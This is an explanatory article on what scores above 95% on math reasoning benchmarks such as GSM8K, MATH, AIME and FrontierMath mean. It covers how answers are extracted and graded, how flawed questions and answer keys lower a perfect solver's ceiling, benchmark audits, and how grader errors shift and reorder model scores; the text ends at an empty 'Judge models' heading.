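# What a score above 95% on a math reasoning benchmark means: errors, grading, saturation and statistical significance

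## How a math benchmark turns answers into a percentage

A math benchmark is a fixed set of math questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models, mostly large language models like those behind ChatGPT. The tester gives the model every question, marks its replies against an answer key, and publishes the percentage marked correct, called the accuracy. When a company announces that its new model scored 97% on a math test, it means that 97% of the model's answers were marked correct.

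The best models now score above 95% on several well-known math tests, often within a percentage point or two of each other. The meaning of such a score depends on how the testers arrived at it, and the easiest way to see this is to follow a single question through the whole process.

### One question, start to finish

GSM8K is a collection of grade-school word problems from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the collection, includes a sample problem about a kennel with three German Shepherds and two bulldogs. Each German Shepherd eats 5 kilograms of food a day and each bulldog eats 3. How many kilograms does the kennel need for a week?

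A model's reply usually contains some working and then an answer. Here the working should give 3 × 5 = 15 kilograms a day for the Shepherds and 2 × 3 = 6 for the bulldogs, which makes 21 a day and 21 × 7 = 147 for the week. The working earns no marks, but it helps the model reach the right answer. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a small model to give the answer straight away, its accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%.

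Next, the tester has to find the answer in the reply, usually by telling the model in the prompt how to mark it. For its *AIME* leaderboard, for example, Vals AI tells the model to reason step by step and put its final answer inside a "boxed" command, which draws a frame around it in mathematical typesetting. A program then extracts the boxed answer, "147", and compares it with the key, ignoring the rest of the reply. The model gets one point for a match and none otherwise.

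Cobbe and colleagues also printed the answers that their own models, all variants of OpenAI's GPT-3, gave to the kennel problem. Some gave the correct answer, 147. The largest model, in one of its two set-ups, multiplied a single dog's portion by seven for each breed, added 35 and 21, and answered 56. A smaller one answered 49. Both wrong answers score zero, as a blank answer would. A reply that reached 147 through faulty working would get full marks, and Cobbe and colleagues note that models do reach correct answers this way.

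The last step is to average. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer 147 on one try and 56 on the next, and careful testers put each question several times. If four attempts give 147, 147, 56 and 147, the model's score on the kennel problem is 3/4. For a benchmark of n questions,

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

where s₁ is the share of correct attempts at question 1, s₂ the share at question 2, and so on. Every question counts the same, however hard it is. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, a project that tests models on new math competitions, took four attempts per question. Vals AI takes eight. Its AIME board covers 60 questions, so each percentage on it rests on 480 answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a Google model, stood first there in April 2026 with 98.13%, which works out at 471 right answers and 9 wrong ones. The two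 models that tied for second had 96.88%, or 465 right.

### Why the answers are numbers

A test made of numerical answers is a slightly odd way to measure mathematical ability, since mathematicians spend much of their time on proofs, but it is easy to grade. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, wanted to mark each reply right or wrong by exact match. The alternative was to score free text with a measure such as BLEU, which rates how much a text's wording overlaps with a reference text. That overlap is a poor guide to whether somebody has solved an equation.

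Exact match works only if each answer can be written in one way, or nearly so. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote the answer key using strict rules (simplified fractions, polynomials in decreasing degree) and had the grading program accept common variants, so that 0.5 counts as 1/2 and an answer with a missing unit can still be marked correct. A computer can then mark thousands of replies without anyone reading them.

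Proofs take far more work to grade. When Balunovic and colleagues tested models on olympiad proofs, expert graders wrote a marking scheme, and then two judges graded each solution independently and justified their marks. That is feasible for six problems and a handful of models, but not for 5,000 questions every time a company releases a new model.

Even the hardest test below relies on final answers. A mathematician who wrote problems for FrontierMath recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that every answer had to be a single exact number of roughly 20 or more digits, however abstract the question, and says this requirement made a benchmark of that size possible. Such long answers also make guessing very unlikely to succeed. Even on a test whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a blind guess is right only one time in a thousand, too rarely to matter much.

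### The tests, and how long they lasted

GSM8K, released in 2021, has about 8,500 problems. Most are for training models, and *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) reports that 1,319 are for testing. The problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them, but the models of 2021 could not. Cobbe and colleagues estimated, using what they called a naive extrapolation, that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to reach 80% with ordinary training on the problems. This is about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 had. Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports that GPT-4 scored 92% two years later.

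MATH came out the same year as GSM8K and is much harder. It has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. The answers are numbers or short expressions. The best model Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored 6.9%, and they forecast that a model would need 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, which was even more pessimistic than the forecast for GSM8K. They also gave six university students 20 of the problems, with an hour to solve them and no calculator. The student who disliked mathematics got 8 right. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right and missed the other two because of arithmetic errors.

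Models took two years to pass that mark by a wide margin. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) reported a model that solved 78% of a representative subset of the MATH test questions. This subset, now called MATH-500, has 500 problems from all seven subjects and all five levels (*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, 2026). In 2024, OpenAI's o1 reached 94.8% on MATH, according to Skuse.

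A 2026 model can probably score above 92% on GSM8K and above 94.8% on MATH. Those are roughly the scores models had reached when researchers turned to other tests. In 2025, Balunovic and colleagues already described both tests as largely saturated, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish between them.

Researchers then turned to live competitions. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is for high-school students who did well in an earlier round. It has two papers a year, each with 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A typical contestant gets four to six questions right. The Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) is another high-school contest, but its answers can also be fractions, roots and other expressions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses 33 questions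 from the February 2026 HMMT and leaves out the problems that asked for a proof or a construction.

Model scores on both AIME and HMMT rose from below 15% to above 90% within about two years. On the Vals AI leaderboard for AIME, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 scored 13.96%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, released in February 2026, scored 98.13%. On the 2025 HMMT, models from before September 2024 scored under 10%, while xAI's Grok 4 reached 92.5% in 2025. The top 1% of human contestants averaged 84.4% on the 2025 AIME and 66.8% on the 2025 HMMT. Balunovic and colleagues correctly guessed at the time that such contests might be saturated as early as 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the AIME and the HMMT of February 2026, and Dekoninck and colleagues retired the two tests from their active comparisons. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 100%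 on AIME 2026.

*Omni-MATH* (2024) was an attempt to make a benchmark both harder and larger. It contains 4,428 olympiad-level problems with checkable final answers, according to *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025). In that 2025 comparison, DeepSeek R1 came first on Omni-MATH, although OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini had beaten it on AIME. So the ranking of models can depend on which competition math benchmark is used.

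FrontierMath, which the research organisation Epoch AI launched in late 2024, goes beyond competition problems. OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the current total at 338 problems, with 295 in the three lower tiers and 43 in a fourth, exceptionally hard tier. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The model may run code while working, and it submits its answer as a short Python program that returns a number or other mathematical object.

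When FrontierMath launched, the best models solved 2% of its problems, and *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that those involved expected scores to stay below 5% for years. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that GPT-5 had reached 24.83% by September 2025, and Skuse reported 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro in 2026. All these results come from the first version of the test, before Epoch AI revised it in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of the problems.

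The tests vary widely in size, so the same percentage allows very different numbers of mistakes. The last two columns assume one attempt per question.

| Benchmark | Year | Questions | Level | Answer | Value of one question, in percentage points | Most wrong answers a score above 95% allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2021 | 1,319 | grade school | number | 0.08 | 65 |
| MATH | 2021 | 5,000 | high-school contests | number or expression | 0.02 | 249 |
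| MATH-500 | 2023 | 500 | as MATH | as MATH | 0.2 | 24 |
| AIME | every year | 30 | invitational contest | whole number, 0 to 999 | 3.3 | 1 |
| HMMT February | 2026 edition | 33 | hard high-school contest | number or expression | 3.0 | 1 |
| Omni-MATH | 2024 | 4,428 | olympiad | number or expression | 0.02 | 221 |
| FrontierMath | 2024, revised 2026 | 338 | research | number or other exact object | 0.3 | 16 |

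### Where the missing points come from

If a model scores 97%, the missing 3% can come from real mistakes by the model, flawed questions, grading errors and chance, and the published score does not show how much each contributed.

A real mistake is the kind GPT-3 made with the dogs. A question is flawed if its answer key is wrong, its wording allows several answers, or it can't be solved as stated. After one round of repairs to GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues had contractors solve a sample of the problems again, and the contractors still disagreed on 1.7% of them. If that rate holds for the 1,319 test questions, about 22 are doubtful, which is more than half the number missed by a model that scores 97%.

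Formatting can cause grading errors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never put its answer in the box, regardless of the prompt, so the program that Dekoninck and colleagues used had trouble finding answers the model had given. They now ask a model to restate its answer whenever the format is wrong.

Doroshenko gives GPT-5.4 a score of 99.17% on AIME 2026 and its successor, GPT-5.5, 97% on the same 30 questions. With four attempts per question, the gap is two or three answers out of 120. A difference that small could be due to chance, so it is too small to conclude that OpenAI's newer model is worse at math.

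A score can also be too high. Competition questions circulate online, and a model that was trained on them may be recalling answers rather than working them out. Vals AI notes that performance can vary considerably between the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers, and familiarity with the older one may be a reason. Favourable settings can raise a score too. Epoch AI's standard FrontierMath run stops a model after a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) acknowledges that Google's research system had no such limit when it solved 23 of 48 problems in the hardest tier, a record at the time.

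## Wrong answer keys and unclear questions

Models lose some points on math benchmarks because the questions or answer keys are faulty. When contractors re-solved a sample of GSM8K for Cobbe and colleagues, they disagreed on 1.7% of the problems, and later audits of GSM8K and FrontierMath found considerably more faults. On a test with wrong keys, a model that solves every problem correctly scores below 100%, because a perfect score requires matching the wrong answers in the key.

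### What a flawed question looks like

The simplest flaw is a wrong answer in the key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, give an example from SVAMP, a collection of short arithmetic word problems. Someone has 14 bags with an equal number of cookies in each, and 28 cookies and 86 candies in total. How many bags of cookies are there? The answer is 14, which is given in the problem, but the key has 2, the number of cookies in each bag. Whoever wrote the key probably answered the question that usually follows this kind of set-up. As a result, a model loses the point for reading the question correctly and would get it by skimming and dividing 28 by 14.

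In GSM8K, unclear questions are much more common than wrong keys. One problem starts with ten stalls that hold 20 cows each. Mr. Sylas buys 40 more cows and divides them equally among "the twenty stalls". The question is how many cows are now in 8 of the stalls. With ten stalls, each gets 4 new cows and holds 24, so the answer is 192. With twenty, each gets 2 and holds 22, so the answer is 176. If there are twenty stalls but only ten had cows in them at first, the answer depends on which eight you count. Vendrow and colleagues class this as a contradiction and have a separate class for ambiguous questions, but the effect on the score is the same, because several answers are defensible and the key has only one of them.

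Other questions leave out something the solver needs. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, includes a high-school math question about a curve "given parametrically by the equations", but the equations are missing. All four options involve π, so a model that guesses has a one in four chance of being right.

Research-level tests have the same flaws. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an error in the statement of a public sample problem. Several models had correctly solved the problem as written, getting 281718171540, but its author had intended a different answer.

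### The ceiling

A short formula shows how much damage flawed questions do. Let e be the share of questions with a wrong key, a the model's true accuracy (the share of sound questions it gets right), and m the probability that the model's answer matches a wrong key. The sound questions make up a share 1 − e of the test, and the model earns a point on each with probability a. On the remaining share e, it earns a point with probability m. So

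observed accuracy = (1 − e)a + em

Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong and the models never match a wrong one, so e = 0.05 and m = 0. A model with a true accuracy of 99% then scores 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%, and one with a true accuracy of 96% scores 0.95 × 0.96, or about 91%. The gap between them barely shrinks, from 3 points to 2.85. But the weaker model makes four times as many mistakes as the stronger one (4% against 1%), while its error rate calculated from the published scores is only about one and a half times as high (8.8% against 5.95%). Somebody using these scores to choose a model for a thousand calculations could therefore underestimate the difference between making 10 errors and making 40.

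The ceiling is the score of a perfect solver. Setting a = 1 gives

ceiling = 1 − e + em = 1 − e(1 − m)

which is 95% in this example. A perfect solver has no way of matching a key that is plainly wrong, so for such keys m is zero and the ceiling is simply 1 − e. Unclear questions are different, because a perfect solver may happen to read one the way its author did. For those, m can be a half or more, and the ceiling comes down by less than the number of flawed questions would suggest.

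A score above 1 − e is therefore a warning sign. If a model scores 97% on the same test, where 5% of the keys are wrong, at most 95 points can come from questions with correct keys. At least 2 points must come from matching wrong keys, so the model matched at least 40% of them (0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4).

Some explanations are innocent. The auditors may have overestimated e, or counted as errors some unclear questions that the model interpreted as the author did. The model may also have made the same mistake as the author, as a model that read the cookie question carelessly would. The worrying explanation is that the model's training data included the answer key and the model memorized the answers, including the wrong ones.

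When a model gives the same wrong answer as the key, the strength of the evidence that it has seen that answer before depends on the type of answer. Two people can easily make the same mistake in a one-step sum, so a match there is weak evidence. FrontierMath uses long answers, and Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, put the chance of guessing one correctly without the mathematical work at under 1%. A model that regularly reproduced wrong answers of that kind would almost certainly have seen them before.

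### Cleaning fifteen old benchmarks

Researchers who retire a benchmark once models score 90 to 95% usually assume that the remaining errors come from bad questions. Vendrow and colleagues, at MIT, wanted to know whether this was true. If some of those errors were real mistakes by the model, it could be unreliable on easy questions without anyone noticing.

The researchers then built "platinum benchmarks" by repairing or removing the flawed questions in old benchmarks, so that a perfect solver can score 100%. They used fifteen benchmarks, covering math, logic, tables, reading comprehension, common sense and images, and took random samples from the larger ones. They gave every question to several leading models, and a person inspected each question that at least one model got wrong. When only the answer key was wrong, they corrected it, but they deleted questions with faulty wording because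 many of these have no simple repair. To fix the question about the curve, for instance, they would have had to invent a set of equations, in effect writing a new question.

These are the results for the six math benchmarks, in roughly increasing order of difficulty. The last column is the total of deletions and corrected keys.

| Benchmark | Questions examined | Deleted | Key corrected | Flawed share |
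|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleOp | 159 | 9 | 0 | 5.7% |
| SingleEq | 109 | 9 | 0 | 8.3% |
| MultiArith | 174 | 3 | 3 | 3.4% |
| SVAMP | 300 | 27 | 3 | 10.0% |
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 1 | 9.0% |
| MMLU high-school math | 270 | 2 | 0 | 0.7% |

The main cause of the errors is bad wording. Vendrow and colleagues deleted 76 questions and corrected only 7 answer keys. Difficult mathematics can't be the main cause, because the hardest of the six math benchmarks is also by far the cleanest. Outside math, the worst case was a set of 600 questions about photographs, from which Vendrow and colleagues removed 352. One of these was whether a baby had socks on, when there was no way to tell from the picture.

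The paper's text gives an error rate of 5% for GSM8K, but the counts in the table come to 9%. The higher figure would mean about 119 flawed questions among the 1,319 in the full test, while a score above 95% allows at most 65 wrong answers. GSM8K therefore shows the warning sign. Leading models were scoring about 95% at the time, and with e = 0.09 a perfect solver would have to match the key on 44% of the flawed questions to reach that score. The innocent explanation may well be enough, since 26 of the 27 flaws were in the wording. Many unclear questions have one reading that most people would choose, and a model that chooses it too gets the point.

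Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss flawed questions, so their counts are minimums. A person reviewed only the questions that some model had failed, and a flawed question stayed in the benchmark if every model gave the answer in the key.

On most of the fifteen benchmarks, flawed questions had caused more than half of the apparent failures. The errors that remained after cleaning were the models' own, and on most of the benchmarks, including elementary word problems, no model reached 100%. In one question that most of the models failed, someone stirs coffee with a pen for lack of a spoon and regrets it because "it got full of ink". The model has to decide whether "it" is the pen or the coffee. The answer is the coffee, but models including OpenAI's o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 got it wrong. When asked which of two events came second, several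 models named the first more than 85% of the time.

Those failures came from models of January 2025 and are now out of date. By June 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was solving 87% of the problems in the three lower tiers of FrontierMath, so it may no longer fail the question about a pen in a cup of coffee. It could still get other easy questions wrong, since the 2025 models failed that one when they could already do high-school mathematics. Only a new test on a clean set of easy questions would show whether newer models get them all right.

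### Finding suspect questions from the pattern of answers

Reading every question that some model fails is manageable for a benchmark with a few hundred questions, but MMLU has 14,000. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, tried to narrow the search with statistics that testing experts have long used on human exams. The method requires no understanding of the questions, only a table of which models got which questions right.

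Their starting point is something that testers already assume when they publish a single percentage, namely that the total score sums up how good a model is. Truong and colleagues show that, if this is strictly true, the answers must follow a formula known as the Rasch model:

P(model i gets question j right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − zⱼ)))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and on every question that chance rises with ability. So on a sound question, models that answer correctly should tend to have higher total scores than models that don't. If they tend to have lower scores, the question may be flawed.

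The cookie problem shows how this could happen. Suppose four models have total scores of 90, 92, 95 and 97. The two weaker models misread the question and answer 2, which matches the wrong key, while the two stronger models answer 14 and are marked wrong. The correlation between the results on this question (1, 1, 0, 0) and the total scores is −0.93, but it should be positive for a sound question.

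Truong and colleagues use this correlation with the total score as one of three signals. The second is the average correlation between a question and each of the other questions, adjusted for the fact that answers are only right or wrong. The third also compares a question with all the others, and measures how far the association exceeds what chance would produce. For each signal, a low or negative value means an expert should read the question.

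They tested the signals on GSM8K, where a larger version of the MIT revision marks 88 of 997 questions as invalid (8.8%, in line with the 9% in the table above). The signals found invalid questions faster than two simpler measures of disagreement between models, one of which was used in the MIT study. The questions ranked most suspicious were very often invalid, but the rate of new finds dropped quickly further down the list, and no single signal found all the invalid questions.

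Truong and colleagues then applied the method to nine benchmarks, including tests of medical reasoning and of Thai. To save experts time, a language model first read the flagged questions and wrote short justifications for the experts to check. On the benchmark with the best result, the experts confirmed that 84% of the flagged questions were flawed. This figure doesn't measure how many flawed questions the method missed.

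A flag is only a reason to check a question, because the method assumes that models have a single ability, which is never quite true. If a model is weak overall but unusually good at geometry, a sound geometry question can produce a suspicious pattern. Truong and colleagues work through this case and find that negative correlations can appear when questions depend on very different skills.

Their most striking result is about the ranking. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was among the strongest of early 2025, stood third from the bottom on GSM8K before the revision and second from the top after it. The ceiling formula suggests how a good model can end up so low. Imagine a test on which 9% of the questions are flawed, and two models with these made-up numbers:

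| | True accuracy | Flawed keys matched | Observed score | Score on the sound questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | none | 90.1% | 99% |
| Model B | 96% | half | 91.9% | 96% |

Model B makes four times as many real mistakes as Model A but still scores higher, because it gets 4.5 points from flawed questions on which Model A gets none. This may have happened to DeepSeek-R1, but that is a guess. Scores on GSM8K were so close, though, that a few flawed questions could move a model many places in the ranking.

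### The FrontierMath audit

Checking a GSM8K problem takes a minute or two, but checking a FrontierMath problem means repeating much of the work of solving it, which takes a specialist hours and sometimes days. This may be why the estimates of FrontierMath's error rate were so far off. At the launch in 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* later gave the original estimate as 7%, counting fatal ambiguities and faults in the answer key or the grading program. The same article said that the models of the time could solve at most 70% of the problems, even with many repeated runs, and errors in the test probably account for some of the remaining 30%.

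For a while, Epoch AI repaired faulty problems as it found them. In January 2026 it found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One had an error in its grading program, so Epoch AI re-graded the old answers and found that five model versions had solved it. The other had an error in its statement, so Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10%, and two solved it. The scored set had 48 problems, so each repair could change a model's score by about two percentage points.

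On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI said in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. A human review followed. According to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the version released on 12 June corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in the three lower tiers, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. In total, 147 of the original 350 problems (42%) were corrected or removed.

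Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the errors as small but critical, and reported that all scores were higher on the new version and the rankings were similar. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 87% on the lower tiers and 88% on Tier 4. Models released since then have scored up to 100% on Tier 4, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which uses Epoch AI's data.

GPT-5.5's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 seems to have roughly doubled after the correction, although the model stayed the same. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists a score of 35.4% on the old version. Epoch AI's newsletter gives no figure for GPT-5.5 on the new version, and the available numbers are second-hand, so the exact score is uncertain. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by an agency that advises companies on AI, quotes 72.5% ± 7.1 points from a leaderboard called LM Council.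 The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives about 75%.

This is more than the ceiling formula predicts. On the old Tier 4, 19 of 50 problems were flawed, so the ceiling was about 62% if no model matched a wrong key. GPT-5.5's score of 35.4% then corresponds to a true accuracy of about 57%, well short of 72.5%. The formula is more accurate on the lower tiers, where the ceiling was about 57%. GPT-5.5 Pro, a version that uses more computing power, scored 52.4% there, which corresponds to 91%, close to the 87.7% that Digital Applied quotes for it on the new version. The calculation assumes that the flawed problems were as hard as the sound ones. On Tier 4, the flawed problems may have been easier once Epoch AI had corrected them, or the newer runs may have used better settings. Luck could also explain part of the gap, since the new tier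 has only 41 scored problems.

FrontierMath's rankings held up despite errors in 42% of the problems, while errors in 9% of GSM8K sent DeepSeek-R1 almost to the bottom. If m is about the same for every model, flawed questions shrink all the gaps by the same factor and don't change the order. FrontierMath's long answers keep m close to zero for every model, at least where the key is simply wrong. The gaps were also wide. On the old lower tiers, GPT-5.5 scored 51.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 36.9%. On GSM8K, the answers were short, the models could differ in how many flawed keys they matched, and the real differences between them were tiny.

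### Does cleaning a test just raise the scores?

An obvious objection is that if researchers look for flaws among the questions that models fail, and then delete the flawed ones, scores go up whether or not the increase is warranted. AI developers would like that result, and one of them, OpenAI, paid for the FrontierMath benchmark.

Deleting problems can't explain much of the change in FrontierMath scores. GPT-5.5's old Tier 4 score of 35.4% means it solved 17 of 48 problems. The new version of the tier has 43 problems, but two are public and don't count, which leaves 41. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed every deleted problem, the deletions alone would raise its score only to 17 out of 41, or 41%. The table gives the same calculation for two other systems. The new scores are the ones Digital Applied quotes.

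| System | Old Tier 4 score | Most that deletions alone could give | New Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% (17 of 48) | 41% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.6% (19 of 48) | 46% | 78.0% |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% (23 of 48) | 56% | 75.6% |

The rest of the rise must come from problems that are still in the test. A score of 72.5% is about 30 of 41 problems, some 13 more than GPT-5.5 had solved before. Epoch AI corrected 12 problems in the tier. Some of the gain may come from fresh attempts at problems that nobody changed. Deletion matters even less on the lower tiers, where GPT-5.5 had solved 150 of 290 problems. Removing five problems it had failed would raise its score from 51.7% to 52.6%.

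After an answer key is corrected, a model gets the point only if its answer matches the new key, which is very unlikely to happen by luck on FrontierMath.

The MIT study relied much more on deletion, removing 26 of its 300 GSM8K questions and correcting one. But on most of the cleaned sets, no model scored 100%, as every model would have if Vendrow and colleagues had simply deleted whatever the models failed. A general rise in scores also would not have moved DeepSeek-R1 from third lowest to second.

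Part of the objection is right. A person who already knows that a model failed a question may be quicker to call it unclear, and nearly all of the GSM8K deletions were judgements about wording. Also, when the models' answers match a wrong key, nobody checks the question, so the models keep points they should lose.

Wrong keys that every model matches, and that auditors therefore miss, inflate high scores only slightly. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong, every model matches the same half of them, and the auditors delete only the other half. A model with a true accuracy of 96% would then score 96.1% on the cleaned test, while one with a true accuracy of 50% would score 51.3%. To remove even this inflation, auditors would have to check a random sample of the questions that every model passes, and some scores would then go down.

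## How answers are graded, and how graders err

Even when the question and answer key are sound, a grader can mark a correct answer wrong because it is written differently from the key. *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), an article from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, describes a benchmark where the key was "$5" and the grading system marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" wrong. The article is about a search for flawed questions by Truong and colleagues, who list grading faults separately from ambiguous questions and wrong keys. Their example is a grader that accepts "4" and rejects "4.00".

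### From reply to verdict

In automatic grading, a program finds the final answer in the model's reply, converts it to a standard form, and checks whether it equals the answer in the key. Some testers then pass the answers the program rejected to a judge model, a language model used as a grader.

The first three steps all went wrong on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of freely downloadable models. Its math test used 1,324 of the hardest questions from MATH. According to the company's post *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the grading program looked for the answer in a fixed closing sentence that started with "Final answer is" and ended with "I hope it is correct". The prompt included five examples of this format. If a model wrote "So it's 1/9" instead, or put its answer in a box, the program found nothing to grade and the model scored zero on that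 question.

Once the grading program has found the answer, it has to convert the text into a mathematical object. The leaderboard used SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and the conversion failed on "100%", on intervals and on matrices. It turned the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 into the number 0.

The last step is to compare the two answers. A program can subtract one expression from the other and simplify, and if the result is zero, the two are equal. The leaderboard's program was less thorough and treated "k = 1" and "1" as different answers. It also treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different, but 0.333333 is only approximately a third, so someone has to decide how much rounding to allow.

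In February 2025 Hugging Face switched to its own new checker, Math-Verify, and regraded all 3,751 models ever submitted. The average model gained 61 correct answers, or 4.66 percentage points. DeepSeek's models almost tripled their scores, because they usually put their answers in a box, where the old program couldn't find them. Regrading moved some models up 200 places or more in the overall ranking.

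A small test needs a more careful grader than this one, because each answer makes up a larger share of the score. Balunovic and colleagues therefore wrote their own parser for MathArena and had a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grade the same answers. When the two grades differ, a person reads the reply. Their software also flags suspiciously short replies, which may have been cut off, and replies where the right answer appears in the working but the parser failed to extract it.

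### How often the rules reject right answers

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four graders without using any model's replies. Xin took 4,990 reference answers, partly from GSM8K and MATH, and rewrote them in ways that can't change their value, such as adding a full stop or a line break. Rejecting such a rewrite is always a mistake, so nobody needs to check the result by hand. The best grader accepted 95.2% of the rewrites. The worst, Math-Verify set to look for plain expressions, accepted 53.8%. With its default settings, Math-Verify accepted 79.9%, and the two settings disagreed on half of the rewrites. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures under the default settings. For example, Math-Verify rejected "½." but accepted "½".

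One of the four graders also accepted wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000 so that rounded decimals would pass. As a result, it accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct value was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer it could parse when the correct value was 10,000 or higher. This fault would never show on AIME, where no answer exceeds 999.

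Real models don't add stray full stops that often, so Xin's percentages are not the share of points that models lose. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on real replies from a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters, which answered questions sampled from several large collections. GPT-4o decided which answers were really correct, and it agreed closely with human annotators on a sample of 1,000. The table shows the share of correct answers that each checker rejected.

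| Questions | Verl (mostly string matching) | Qwen-Math | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| DeepScaleR (math) | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| ORZ-Math (math) | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| Skywork-OR1 (harder math) | 22% | 14% | 12% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 65% | 42% | 53% |

When these checkers accepted an answer, it was correct at least about 99% of the time. Nearly all their mistakes were rejections of correct answers. In one case, the answer key used the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 things from n, and the model wrote the equivalent formula n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. In another, the key was π/4 and the model answered 45°.

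Huang and colleagues also found that the checkers rejected more correct answers from strong models than from weak ones. They attribute this to only the strong models solving the complicated questions, which have complicated answers. If so, the problem gets worse as models improve, at least on tests whose answers are expressions. Whole-number answers are much easier to check correctly.

### What grading errors do to a score

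Let a be the model's true accuracy, r the rate at which the grader rejects right answers, and w the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Then

observed accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

The first term is the right answers that the grader accepts, and the second is the wrong answers that it accepts. Suppose Model A has a true accuracy of 96% and Model B 94%, and the grader never accepts a wrong answer (w = 0). Model A tends to write its answers in unusual forms, so the grader rejects 4% of its right answers, but only 1% of Model B's.

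- Model A: 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.2%
- Model B: 0.94 × 0.99 = 93.1%

The weaker model comes out ahead only because r differs between the models. If r and w are the same for both, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − r − w, and the order stays the same. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors in AI training, uses the same factor to describe how much of the true signal remains after faulty grading. To reverse a true gap of 2 points near the top of the scale, the grader has to reject about 2% more of the better model's right answers. The DeepSeek models on the old leaderboard lost far more of their right answers than that.

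For a model that is nearly always right, r matters much more than w. At a true accuracy of 96%, out of every 100 answers, the grader could wrongly reject 96 but wrongly accept only 4. Even accepting half of all wrong answers would add only 2 points to the score. Grading errors are therefore more likely to make a score above 95% from a rule-based checker too low than too high. If w = 0, such a score also means that the grader rejected less than 5% of the model's right answers.

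Grading mistakes can make up a large share of a model's recorded errors. In the example above, Model A got 4% of the questions wrong, and the grader rejected correct answers to another 3.8%, so nearly half of the recorded errors are the grader's. Gupta and Joshi report a real case, an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct.

If a tester knows r and w, the formula can be turned round:

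true accuracy = (observed accuracy − w) / (1 − r − w)

For Model A this gives 0.922 / 0.96 = 96%, which is correct. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly includes a judge's error rates in the estimate of a model's accuracy, and allows them to vary between kinds of output. But it is difficult to know these rates accurately enough. If the tester believes r is 2% when it is really 4%, the corrected score for Model A is 94%, and its 2-point lead over Model B disappears again.

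### Judge models

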